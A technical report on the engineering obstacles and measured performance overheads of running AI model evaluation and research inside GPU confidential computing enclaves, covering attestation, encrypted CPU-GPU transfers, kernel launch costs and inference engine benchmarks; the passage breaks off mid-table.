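# Engineering obstacles to running frontier-scale research inside confidential computing

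## What confidential computing protects and what research on a large model requires

Confidential computing lets software run on a machine whose owner cannot read the data the software processes. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a program must decrypt the data to compute on it, and anyone with full control of the machine can then copy it from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this, giving the program memory that neither the machine's administrators nor its operating system can read. In *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, a white paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, Nertney (2023) makes the commercial case for it by citing laws that make it hard for companies to use personal, health and financial records in AI.

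Large AI models raise a similar problem, with the model itself as the secret. A company that has trained one will not give its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, up to a few trillion of them) to an outside researcher, because anyone with a single copy could run the model anywhere. So the researcher, like a customer, can usually only send text and read the reply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access and describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Academic researchers face the same limit. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) points out that commercial interfaces do not give scientists a model's activations or gradients. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Gradients measure how much an output would shift if one of the model's internal numbers changed slightly.

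In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) review the evidence and conclude that the restriction matters a good deal. Black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and tests that tamper with a model's internals have exposed dangerous capabilities that prompting missed. But they also acknowledge a risk to the model's owner, because an evaluator with activations and gradients has a better chance of reconstructing parts of the model, possibly even its weights. They suggest secure enclaves as one remedy, but say such tools probably have to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

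Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" access for an arrangement that would satisfy both sides, in which the researcher can run arbitrary processes on the model but cannot copy its parameters. With an enclave, the weights would enter protected memory, the researcher's program would run next to them, and only results would come out. The hardware keeps outsiders from reading the memory, but a program inside the enclave can read the weights and could write them out, so someone also has to check the program or restrict its output. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) cites a similar requirement from the research organisation RAND that, for the models most in need of protection, the code inside the enclave should be prespecified, audited and signed.

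### Enclaves, attestation and confidential mode

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the hardware disables debugging features such as breakpoints, traces and counters, which would otherwise let an outsider follow the computation, and that it can produce signed proof of what code is running.

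For work on AI models, the enclave usually begins with a whole virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others under the control of a program called the hypervisor. In a confidential VM, the CPU encrypts the VM's memory using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology. Each confidential VM has its own temporary key, and a circuit in the CPU's memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Programs inside the VM run without modification, but the hypervisor cannot read the memory's contents.

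Attestation gives a remote model owner evidence that the machine is set up this way. As the software loads, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of it, called the measurement, which changes if even one byte of the software changes. The hardware then signs a report of its measurements and security settings with a key that traces back to a secret fixed in the chip at manufacture. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of known good values. If they match, the owner releases the key that decrypts the weights, which can then be used only inside that confidential VM. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, this exchange typically happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests afterwards. The approval covers only the exact software that the hardware measured, so it suits a finished product better than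 research whose software constantly changes.

Until 2023 no commercial GPU could join such an enclave. This was a serious gap because GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic in a large model. NVIDIA closed it with the H100, a GPU of its Hopper generation, by adding a feature this report calls confidential mode (NVIDIA's documents often write "CC on"). The mode extends the enclave from the CPU to the GPU, and it needs a confidential VM on the CPU side to hold the other end of the encrypted channel. According to Nertney, the GPU can run normally, in confidential mode, or in a developer variant that keeps the encryption but reopens the paths that profiling tools use. To switch settings, an operator must reset the GPU, which erases its memory.

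### The encrypted and unencrypted parts of a server

Large models run on servers, called nodes, that typically hold eight GPUs each. Following a set of weights into one node is the easiest way to see what the hardware encrypts.

The weights arrive over the network or from a disk. Network cards and disks are outside the enclave, and the CPU blocks them from accessing the confidential VM's private memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe the usual solution. Software inside the confidential VM encrypts outgoing data, using the TLS protocol for network traffic and a disk-encryption system such as LUKS for storage, then puts it in a shared memory area that the device can access. Incoming data takes the same route in reverse. Once inside, the weights are held in the server's main memory, encrypted with the confidential VM's key.

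Data moves between the confidential VM and the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and the devices around it. Bus analysers that record PCIe traffic are common laboratory equipment, so the design treats this link as untrusted. Everything sent between the VM and the GPU's protected memory is encrypted and passes through a shared staging area called a bounce buffer.

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) report in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that the GPU protects data in its memory with access controls instead of encryption. It can set aside a large share of its memory, 90% for example, as a protected region. A hardware firewall blocks direct reads and writes from outside, and the GPU hides most of its control registers from the host. A server's main memory sits on separate modules, but the H100's memory shares a package with the processor, so an attacker would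 have to open the package and probe the wiring inside. NVIDIA's designers judged this so impractical that they left it out of the threat model and did not encrypt the memory.

A GPU in confidential mode computes on unencrypted data in unencrypted memory, so its arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth are the same as in normal operation. The slowdown occurs where data and commands cross into the GPU. NVIDIA identifies two causes: data moves more slowly between the CPU and GPU under encryption, and each kernel launch, the command with which the CPU tells the GPU to run one function, takes longer. The launch delay is often the larger of the two when a model is answering prompts. Generating a single token can take hundreds of launches. A program therefore loses little speed if it gives the GPU a long stretch of work at a time, and more if it sends the work in small pieces.

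Most large models also need several GPUs at once, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs in one node or rack. NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode for H100 and H200 systems leaves this traffic unencrypted for speed, while the newer Blackwell systems encrypt it. Traffic to other servers leaves through the network card, and the confidential VM has to encrypt it in software. NVIDIA advertises a rack-scale enclave for its Vera Rubin NVL72 in *Confidential AI Solutions*.

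None of these protections is absolute. Gu and colleagues record that researchers keep finding flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX. Sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope, and everyone involved must still trust the chip makers.

### The demands of different kinds of research

"Research on a model" covers jobs that place very different demands on this machine. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to protect weights against the most capable states, lists training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability among the operations that need direct access to the weights. Its "weight enclaves" are isolated networks inside one building, not the hardware enclaves described above, but the same list of jobs applies here. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider confidential computing relevant to training, fine-tuning and interpretability, though their design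 covers only inference.

The table below lists what each job needs, assuming the model is too big for one GPU. The column for traffic between CPU and GPU matters most, because confidential mode always encrypts that traffic. The last column shows how often a researcher has to change the program, which matters because every change alters the measurement.

| Workload | GPU memory | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic | Code changes |
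|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running prompts | The weights, plus a cache of the conversation so far | Very little data, but a great many kernel launches | GPUs combine partial results throughout the computation | Rare; only the prompts change |
| Reading or steering activations | As for prompts, plus any activations the researcher keeps and any analysis tools | Small if the analysis runs on the GPU; very large if the program copies activations out | As for prompts, plus gathering activations that lie spread over several GPUs | Frequent; each experiment touches different layers in a different way |
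| Taking gradients | The weights, plus activations held over from the forward pass; far more if every weight needs a gradient | Small unless the program copies gradients out | Exchanges in both the forward and the backward pass | Frequent |
| Fine-tuning | For full fine-tuning, the weights, a gradient for each and the optimizer's records; much less when training a small add-on | Training examples in, saved copies of the model out; heavy if the optimizer's records sit in CPU memory | As for gradients, plus combining weight updates at each step | Few if only the data changes; frequent if the training method does |
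| Large-scale training | As for full fine-tuning, spread over many nodes | A steady stream of data in and regular saved copies out | The heaviest of all, within nodes and between them | Frequent during development, fewer once a long run has started |

Running prompts is the least demanding job in every respect except kernel launches. A token of text takes only a few bytes, so an encrypted link can easily carry even a long document.

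Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, can move almost as little data as exchanging text with the model, or vastly more. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer, stored at two bytes each, produces two megabytes of activations per token, compared with a few bytes of text. A researcher who wants to keep all the activations for later study has to send them out through the encrypted path. One who needs only a score, say from a small classifier trained to detect a particular concept, can compute it on the GPU and send out a single number. Steering, in which the researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations at some layer and observes how the model's behaviour changes, also moves very little data. Tlaie and Farrell list steering among the techniques open to outside evaluators, along with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks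 that translate activations into more readable features and need GPU memory of their own. All these methods require the researcher's code to access the middle of the model's computation, which a program built to serve prompts normally doesn't allow.

Gradients require a second pass through the model, from the output back towards the input. The GPU must keep activations from the first pass until the second one uses them, or recompute them. Evaluators use gradients to look for backdoors and to find which parts of an input drove an answer, and may need them only for the input or a few layers. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, is more demanding because its full form needs a gradient for every weight. It also requires storing the optimizer's records. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages per weight.

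Training at the largest scale is hard even for specialists. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe full fine-tuning of an open model with just under three trillion parameters at the company Applied Compute. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up nearly three terabytes. The job put what they call an extraordinary amount of stress on their training, communication and storage systems, and they had to redesign parts of their software to run it efficiently. An enclave for such work would have to handle the same load plus the overhead of encryption.

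Fine-tuning also shows why the number of code changes is worth tracking separately from the amount of computation. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data in their middle tier of access, and fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the formula that defines what the model learns to do better, in the deepest. The two may require nearly identical computation. But the owner can approve one training program and reuse it for new data, whereas a new loss function means new code inside the enclave. NVIDIA's promise that companies can move any model into an enclave "without code changes" means that existing software will run there unmodified. That is useful, but it doesn't solve the problem for researchers, who may change their software within the same day.

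### Lost throughput and added latency

Overhead here means how much slower a run is in confidential mode than the same run without it. Published figures express it in two ways that are easy to confuse. Lost throughput is the drop in tokens processed per second, and added latency is the increase in the time an operation takes, such as producing one token.

Suppose a model needs 10 milliseconds per token normally and 15 in confidential mode. Latency rises by 50%, and throughput for that stream falls from 100 tokens per second to about 67, a loss of one third. In general, if the time per token grows by a fraction *x*, throughput falls by *x*/(1 + *x*), as long as the number of requests in progress stays the same. Doubling the time adds 100% to latency and cuts throughput by 50%, while quadrupling it adds 300% and cuts throughput by 75%. A large overhead therefore looks larger when reported as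 added latency than as lost throughput, but for small overheads the two figures are nearly equal.

One of NVIDIA's own tests shows the small case. With 128 simultaneous requests to a Qwen 3.5 model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, confidential mode reduced throughput by 7.5% and increased the median time per token by 8.1%, as the formula predicts. The formula fits less well elsewhere in the same results. At 32 requests, throughput fell by 6.3% and the median time per token rose by 7.8%. The difference is probably because throughput covers the whole run, including the time spent reading prompts, while time per token covers only the writing of the answer.

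Lost throughput is often the more important of the two for an outside evaluator, because access has a deadline. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week with each model, although at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If throughput falls by a third, a week of computation takes a week and a half.

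## The encrypted path between the processor and the GPU

Confidential mode barely slows a GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA B300, a Blackwell-generation GPU, kept 99.8% of its normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that needed nothing from the CPU took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. Their test of the GPU's own memory ran about 9% slower, which is odd because the GPU does not encrypt that memory. Copies from the confidential VM to the GPU slowed far more, from about 55 GB/s to 11.

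Most public measurements of this path on Blackwell come from three confidential-computing companies. One is Phala, where Yin and Wang work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), from Confidential.ai, reports tests on a server with eight B200s. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), from Tinfoil, reports tests on eight B300s and eight of the older H200s. All three companies used Intel's TDX on the CPU side, so their timings may not apply exactly to AMD machines.

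### The route of a single copy

When a GPU starts in confidential mode, NVIDIA's driver inside the confidential VM authenticates it with a standard protocol called SPDM. The exchange gives both sides a shared secret from which the keys for all later traffic are derived. Gu and colleagues traced this process on an H100 and counted 32 keys for the GPU's copy engines alone. These circuits move data into and out of GPU memory and have their own encryption hardware.

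Suppose a program in the confidential VM copies a block of data to the GPU:

1. The CPU reads the data from the VM's private memory, and the memory controller decrypts it on the way in.
2. The CPU encrypts the data again, this time with a key that the GPU also holds. The cipher, AES-GCM, lets the receiver detect tampering.
3. The CPU writes the encrypted data to the bounce buffer, in memory that the VM has left open to devices.
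4. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the data over PCIe by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes main memory without the CPU's help.
5. The copy engine checks the data, decrypts it and writes it to the protected region of GPU memory.

Results travel the same way in reverse. Each message also uses a new counter value, so an attacker who has recorded an old message cannot send it again as a new one. Without confidential mode, the GPU can fetch the data directly from the program's memory, without encryption or an extra copy.

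This detour is necessary because devices are blocked from accessing private memory. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD machines apply the block page by page. Without it, a hostile hypervisor could use a device to read private pages.

Software on the CPU does the second and third steps, and it is slow compared with the PCIe link. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s for large copies to a B200, on a machine where one CPU core can encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s. They also counted calls to the encryption library during an 8.25 GiB transfer and found 17,505 of them, averaging 517 KB each. The driver evidently cuts a large copy into pieces that fit its bounce buffers. (Elsewhere in the same paper they give 3.5 GB/s for copies to the GPU, and they don't reconcile the two numbers.)

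Small copies get much lower throughput. In the same tests, 64 MB copies ran at 9.64 GB/s, 64 KB copies at 1.86 GB/s and 4 KB copies at only 0.13 GB/s. At these speeds, a 4 KB copy takes about 31 microseconds and a 64 KB copy about 35, so sending sixteen times as much data takes hardly any longer. A program can therefore send many small items faster by packing them together.

### Streams, contexts and blocking copies

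CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs, normally lets programs spend less time waiting for copies by putting work into several queues, called streams. A copy in one stream can run at the same time as a copy or a computation in another.

Yin and Wang found that copies don't overlap this way in confidential mode. They sent 32-byte copies from a B300 to the CPU, and each took 40 microseconds with one stream and 39 with sixteen. With the mode off, the extra streams cut the time from 17 microseconds to 13. On an RTX Pro 6000, a smaller Blackwell GPU, bandwidth stayed at about 5 GB/s however many streams they used.

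Using more contexts did increase bandwidth. A context is the working environment, with its own memory and queues, that CUDA creates for a program on a GPU. Going from one context to 24 raised the RTX Pro 6000's bandwidth from about 5 GB/s to 35 GB/s. On the B300, separate processes with a context each reached 34 GB/s towards the GPU and 40 GB/s back, or 60 to 70% of normal bandwidth. Yin and Wang infer that encrypted copies travel through a limited number of secure copy channels in the GPU's DMA engines, and that all the traffic in one context has to queue for the same few. They could not observe the channels directly, but NVIDIA's operations guide says that the supply of these channels limits how many contexts a confidential system can have.

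Asad and Grunseid were more pessimistic, concluding that encrypted copying can only scale by adding GPUs. In their test, four CPU threads copied no faster than one, and sixteen threads cut the copy speed to the GPU from 10.2 GB/s to 5.4 GB/s. But they ran all the threads in a single context, so their result fits Yin and Wang's explanation and does not rule out gains from more contexts. However, creating eight contexts took Yin and Wang 5.2 seconds, and a program written for one context must be restructured to use several.

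Newer hardware does not seem to increase bandwidth for a single context. Yin and Wang measured about 10 GB/s on an H200, 11.5 on the RTX Pro 6000 and 11 on the B300. Faster encryption probably wouldn't help much either. When they disabled the CPU's basic encryption instructions, two-way bandwidth fell from 40.4 GB/s to 5.5, but disabling only the newer, wider versions reduced it by 3.4%. As GPUs get faster and this path does not, transfers take up a growing share of the total time.

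CUDA's "asynchronous" copy command normally returns at once, so the CPU can do other work while the data moves. In confidential mode the command is still valid, but Yin and Wang found that it blocks the CPU thread until the transfer finishes. NVIDIA acknowledges that many copies become "effectively synchronous".

This problem recurs with every token a language model generates. After each step, the program that runs the model copies the chosen token back to the CPU. The token is only a few bytes, but if the copy blocks the thread that schedules the work, that thread can't prepare the next step, and the GPU sits idle. The remedy is to have a separate thread wait for the copy. This is one of the main changes in CC-aware software, meaning inference or training programs that avoid the operations confidential mode makes slow.

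### Kernel launches and the command channel

The CPU sends commands to the GPU as well as data. Most of these commands are kernel launches, which are small because the function's code is already in GPU memory. A launch contains only the code's location, the function's arguments, and settings such as the number of parallel threads. In normal operation, the CPU writes commands to a queue in main memory called a pushbuffer, and the GPU fetches them by DMA. In confidential mode, commands have to be protected when they cross PCIe.

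Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on a single B200 with a small test program. A launch took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, while waiting for the GPU to finish took about 1.6 microseconds in both modes. On a B300, Verma and Drean found that confidential mode increased the time for a launch from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, and the time for a launch followed by a wait for the result from 14 to 55. On Hopper GPUs, the same two operations took about 2.0 and 2.6 times as long as normal.

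The source of the extra time is less clear. According to Asad and Grunseid, who traced a running program's system calls, every launch passes through an encrypted command channel to the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small control processor on the GPU. But Gu and colleagues found that the GSP communicates only with NVIDIA's kernel driver, whereas launches come from the closed-source CUDA user-mode driver. They speculate that this driver encrypts a launch's arguments and settings and leaves them in a bounce buffer, and that a separate security processor, SEC2, then fetches, checks and decrypts them. They did observe a similar system for the driver's memory-management commands, in which one fixed command decrypts the next into protected memory and the GPU then runs the decrypted command.

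Verma and Drean report that most of the added launch time comes from setup before the encryption, whichever processor is involved, so NVIDIA may be able to reduce it in software. They expect a fix, but outsiders can't make one because the code is closed.

Gu and colleagues found that the command channel to the GSP encrypts the contents of commands but leaves the queue headers readable. An attacker who controls the host can see when commands pass and could alter the queue's pointers to repeat, skip or reorder them. This doesn't expose the weights, but it may reveal something about what the GPU is doing.

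### Eager mode and CUDA graphs

A program in eager mode issues every kernel launch separately. This is convenient for research, because code on the CPU can inspect or change something between any two launches. It is also the slowest way to run a model in confidential mode, since every launch incurs the extra delay.

A CUDA graph avoids most of these launches. The program runs a sequence of kernels once while CUDA records it, and the CPU can then replay the whole sequence with a single command. *PyGraph* (2025) explains that the GPU starts the recorded kernels without the CPU, and that the time saved outweighs the time spent recording when a program repeats the same work many times, as a language model does for each token. The replay command takes little time even for long recordings. On GPUs outside confidential mode, *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime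 Behavior Insight* (2026) measured 1.9 microseconds to launch a graph of one kernel and 5.9 microseconds for a graph of 2,000.

But the recorded sequence is fixed. If the CPU has to make a decision or run the researcher's own code partway through, the program must split the graph at that point or go back to eager mode.

To test how much a graph helps in confidential mode, Asad and Grunseid used an artificial program that imitates a 36-layer language model generating text. Each step needs about 181 kernel launches.

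| How the program ran | Normal | Confidential | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager mode | 2.64 ms per step | 6.36 ms per step | 2.41x |
| One CUDA graph for the whole step | 2.50 ms per step | 2.59 ms per step | 1.04x |

The GPU does the same arithmetic in both rows, so nearly all of the slowdown in eager mode comes from sending commands one at a time. Real inference programs usually fall between these cases. For example, the widely used vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, so it still sends many separate commands per step.

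### Estimating the cost from the number of commands

From these results Asad and Grunseid derive a simple rule:

added time per step = number of submissions × about 12 microseconds

A submission is one command from the CPU, whether it launches a single kernel or replays a whole graph. Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, took 4.51 milliseconds per step outside confidential mode when running in vLLM on one B200 with eight requests at a time. With about 185 submissions per step, the rule predicts about 2.3 milliseconds of added latency, for a total of about 6.8. The measured step in confidential mode took 6.79 milliseconds, an increase of 50%.

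Because the delay per command is fixed, it slows longer steps proportionally less. If a larger model or more requests made a step take 20 milliseconds, the same 2.3 milliseconds would add only 11%. The proportional slowdown is greatest for a researcher studying one prompt at a time on a fast GPU.

The close match in the vLLM example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Asad and Grunseid obtained the figure of 185 by dividing the measured slowdown by 12 microseconds, which guaranteed that the prediction would match. They say 185 is the number of graph pieces, but they show no separate count. Their artificial program allows a real check because its number of launches is known. In eager mode, 181 launches added 3.71 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds each. This is well above the 12 microseconds used in the rule, though they advise treating 12 as a minimum.

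Data copies may also cause some of vLLM's slowdown. Later in their paper, Asad and Grunseid attribute the same 50% to the blocking copy at the end of each step. Yin and Wang, who profiled vLLM on a B300 with a larger model and 128 simultaneous requests, traced almost all of the slowdown to copies. Of the 1.56 seconds added, 1.54 came from 1,138 calls that allocated a little memory and copied a small table to the GPU. They ruled out launches as the cause because switching to eager mode slowed the normal and confidential runs equally.

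Both accounts could be right for their own workloads. With 128 requests, each kernel runs longer, so the CPU probably has time to send the next launches while the GPU is busy, which hides the launch delay. With eight requests on a small model, the GPU finishes quickly and has to wait for each command. An estimate of an experiment's overhead should therefore count blocking copies as well as launches, and treat the rule as a rough lower estimate for programs whose speed depends on the CPU.

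### Why published fixed costs differ

Reported fixed delays for crossing the encrypted path between the processor and the GPU range from 3 to 330 microseconds. Most of this variation arises because the researchers timed different operations on different numbers of GPUs.

| Time | Operation | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 µs | The CPU's encryption work for one small copy | One B200 | Asad and Grunseid |
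| About 12 µs | The increase in the time for one kernel launch | One B200 | Asad and Grunseid |
| 26 µs | The whole of one kernel launch (normally 7.4) | B300 | Verma and Drean |
| About 31 µs | One kernel launch with all eight GPUs in the enclave | Eight B200s | Asad and Grunseid |
| 40 µs | The whole of one 32-byte copy to the CPU (normally 17) | B300 | Yin and Wang |
| About 330 µs | Setup for one copy to the GPU, inferred from timings of a running model | One B300 | Yin and Wang |

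The smallest figure covers only part of a copy. Asad and Grunseid's own speeds imply that a small copy takes 31 to 35 microseconds in total, close to Yin and Wang's 40.

Verma and Drean found that launch overhead doubled when an enclave contained several Blackwell GPUs instead of one. They saw no such jump on Hopper and could not explain the doubling. It affects the largest models, which never fit on one GPU. If a launch takes 31 microseconds instead of 15.7, and a launch without confidential computing still takes 3.45, then 185 submissions add about 5 milliseconds per step instead of 2.3.

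The 330-microsecond delay is the hardest figure to accept as general. Yin and Wang say that every crossing has this delay, but their 32-byte copies took about an eighth of that time, although those copies went in the other direction. In their profile of vLLM, copies into memory that the program had already allocated slowed by only 6 microseconds on average, though some of these may never have left the GPU. The calls that slowed down badly took 1,389 microseconds on average. Reusing memory instead of allocating it again did not help, but turning off the setting that overlaps one step's copies with the next step's work did. These calls probably spent most of their time waiting for earlier transfers to finish, which a lone copy would not have to do.

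### Pinned memory

GPU programmers are usually advised to keep data in pinned memory for speed. Pinned memory is main memory that the operating system will not move, so the GPU can read it directly by DMA. Data in ordinary (pageable) memory normally has to be copied first. In confidential mode the GPU cannot read the VM's private memory at all, so pinning no longer avoids the extra copy.

Verma and Drean found that pinned memory becomes slower than pageable memory in confidential mode. On a B300, copies from pinned memory fell from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s, while copies from pageable memory fell only from 19.2 GB/s to 15.0 GB/s. They don't know why pageable memory is faster, since both kinds of copy go through a bounce buffer, but they guess that NVIDIA has not optimized pinned copies. NVIDIA's inference program, TensorRT-LLM, now replaces some pinned memory with pageable memory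 in confidential mode.

Asad and Grunseid go further and say that confidential VMs on their system do not support pinned buffers. Yet Yin and Wang's programs requested pinned memory without an error. Both can be true if CUDA accepts the request but the GPU still has to go through the driver's bounce buffers. Either way, a program moving large amounts of data in confidential mode should try pageable memory first.

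### The trusted device path

The bounce buffer exists because the CPU treats the GPU as an untrusted device. A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), lets a confidential VM verify a device and then give it direct access to private memory. Intel's version is called TDX Connect and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. The general approach is known as TEE-IO or trusted I/O.

First, the CPU's security software authenticates the GPU and sets up encryption on the PCIe link. The VM then receives evidence of the GPU's identity and firmware and decides whether to accept the GPU. If it does, the hardware check that normally blocks devices from private pages lets this GPU through. Circuits at each end of the link encrypt the traffic as it passes, so the CPU no longer has to encrypt each copy in software or move it through a shared buffer. Every part of the chain has to support this.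 *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the GPU, the CPU and any PCIe switch between them, and *AMD SEV-SNP* adds the guest's software.

The Blackwell systems people were running in 2026 did not have this direct path. Gu and colleagues note that, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590, both Hopper and Blackwell support only transfers through bounce buffers. All three sets of Blackwell measurements found bounce buffers in use, and Asad and Grunseid wrote in June that the direct path was "not yet shipping on this stack". Release notes for a later driver, NVIDIA's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)*, still refer to "bounce-buffer CC modes". Workshop Labs, which worked with Tinfoil to measure training overhead, wrote that Blackwell already has the direct path. That may be true of the chip itself, since NVIDIA presents TEE-IO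 as one of two ways to bring its GPUs into an enclave.

Much of the missing work is in Linux. Version 6.19, from February 2026, added initial support for device authentication and link encryption. The patches in *Implement SEV-TIO PCIe TDISP* would let an AMD confidential VM accept a device through TDISP, but they were still a proposal that month. For Intel, the patch series *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026), posted in March, sets up only link encryption, which Xu describes as a prerequisite for giving a VM a trusted device. In May the maintainers merged groundwork described in *Introduce a "tdx_host" device* (Gao, 2026) into a development branch.

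When the direct path arrives, it should restore most of the lost copying speed and let copies overlap with computation again. Its effect on kernel launches is harder to predict. The GPU could again fetch commands directly from the VM's memory, but Verma and Drean's measurements suggest that much of the launch delay comes from NVIDIA's own setup work. If so, some of the delay may remain until NVIDIA changes its driver or firmware.

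## How much slower a model runs in confidential mode

Published overheads for running a language model in confidential mode range from about 1% to more than 100%. Much of the difference comes from the inference engine, the program that loads the model, groups requests into batches and sends work to the GPU. The main engines in these tests are vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. The figures also depend on how much work the GPU gets at each step and how people report their results.

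The first tests, on Hopper GPUs, found little slowdown. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports an overhead below 7% for most typical queries and almost none for larger models and long sequences. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a throughput loss of 4.4 to 7.5% for a small model on an H100 rented from Microsoft.

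Later results vary more. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) reported throughput gaps of 11.5 to 20.2% on an H100 rented from Google. They divided each gap by the confidential speed instead of the normal one, so the loss as defined earlier was about 10 to 17%. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, Park and Thans (2026) tested machines with Intel and AMD processors and found that vLLM lost 1 to 13% of its throughput and SGLang lost 3 to 66%.

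*PipeLLM* (2024) reports a throughput loss of up to 88.2% when a model is too large for the GPU's memory, because the engine has to keep moving data over the encrypted path.

The table below adds the Blackwell results. "Stock" means the engine as released, and "patched" means a CC-aware version.

| Source | GPU | Model | Engine | Load | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | Stock vLLM | Various batch and prompt sizes | 4.4–7.5% lost throughput |
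| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not named | Up to 100 requests at once | 10–17% lost throughput |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B | Stock vLLM | 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% lost throughput |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Four models of 26 to 35 billion parameters | Stock vLLM | Continuous | 13–28% lost throughput |
| Verma and Drean | One or eight B300s | Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 | Stock vLLM | From one request to a full GPU | 30% to over 100% added latency |
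| Verma and Drean | One or eight B300s | Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 | Patched SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | Various | About 1% added latency at best |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | Stock SGLang | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% lost throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | Patched SGLang | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% lost throughput |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | Patched SGLang | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% lost throughput |

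Most of the people who produced these numbers work for companies that sell confidential computing or the hardware for it. The exceptions are Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla, and three university groups, one of which (Chrapek's) had support from Intel. Sellers have a reason to publish low overheads, but three sellers also published most of the high overheads.

A bigger weakness is that many of the figures come from single runs. Verma and Drean generally ran each test once per mode, as did Yin and Wang, who had to return their B300 before they could repeat everything. Wang and colleagues averaged three trials in their tests of simultaneous requests. Asad and Grunseid put the noise in a single run at about two percentage points, so the difference between a 1% and a 3% overhead could be noise. They also once measured 16% on a workload whose real overhead was 2%, because earlier programs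 had left the GPU in a bad state.

### Why a copy of a few bytes stalls the GPU

An engine writes text one token at a time, and each token needs work from both processors. The GPU runs the model. The CPU decides which requests go into the next batch, prepares their inputs and sends the commands. To keep the GPU busy, modern engines overlap the two jobs:

1. The GPU runs the model for the current step and picks one new token for each request.
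2. The scheduler, a thread on the CPU, orders a copy of those tokens and carries on without waiting for it.
3. While the GPU is still working, the scheduler prepares the next step and queues its commands. It doesn't need to see the new tokens first, because the next step can read them from GPU memory.
4. The GPU moves straight on to the next step. When the copy arrives, the CPU turns the tokens into text and checks whether any answer is finished.

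Confidential mode breaks this sequence at the second stage, where the copy command now blocks the scheduler until the tokens arrive. They can't arrive until the GPU finishes the current step, so the GPU sits idle while the scheduler prepares the next one. The copy takes a few dozen microseconds. Most of the delay comes from the preparation, which often takes several milliseconds and previously ran while the GPU was working.

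Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown with unmodified SGLang and Qwen3-8B on one B200. With 64 requests in progress, confidential mode raised the time per token from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. GPU utilization dropped from 74% to 57%, and power use from 687 to 543 watts. Extra computation would not normally lower a GPU's power use, so the lower power suggests that the GPU was idle more of the time.

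Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model for which SGLang always turns overlap off, lost only 1.7 to 2.8% of its throughput in confidential mode. It partly uses a design called Mamba, in which each step depends on a state left by the previous one. The loss was small partly because the model's steps are longer, so any fixed delay is a smaller share of them. But the delay itself was also much smaller, at 0.36 milliseconds per token with 64 requests, compared with 2.8 for Qwen3-8B, because there was no overlap to lose.

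### What the fixes recover

The simplest fix is to turn overlap off, which vLLM allows with one setting. Yin and Wang tried it on a B300 with Qwen3.6-27B and 128 simultaneous requests.

| Scheduling in vLLM | Normal | Confidential | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapped (the default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s | 21.5% |
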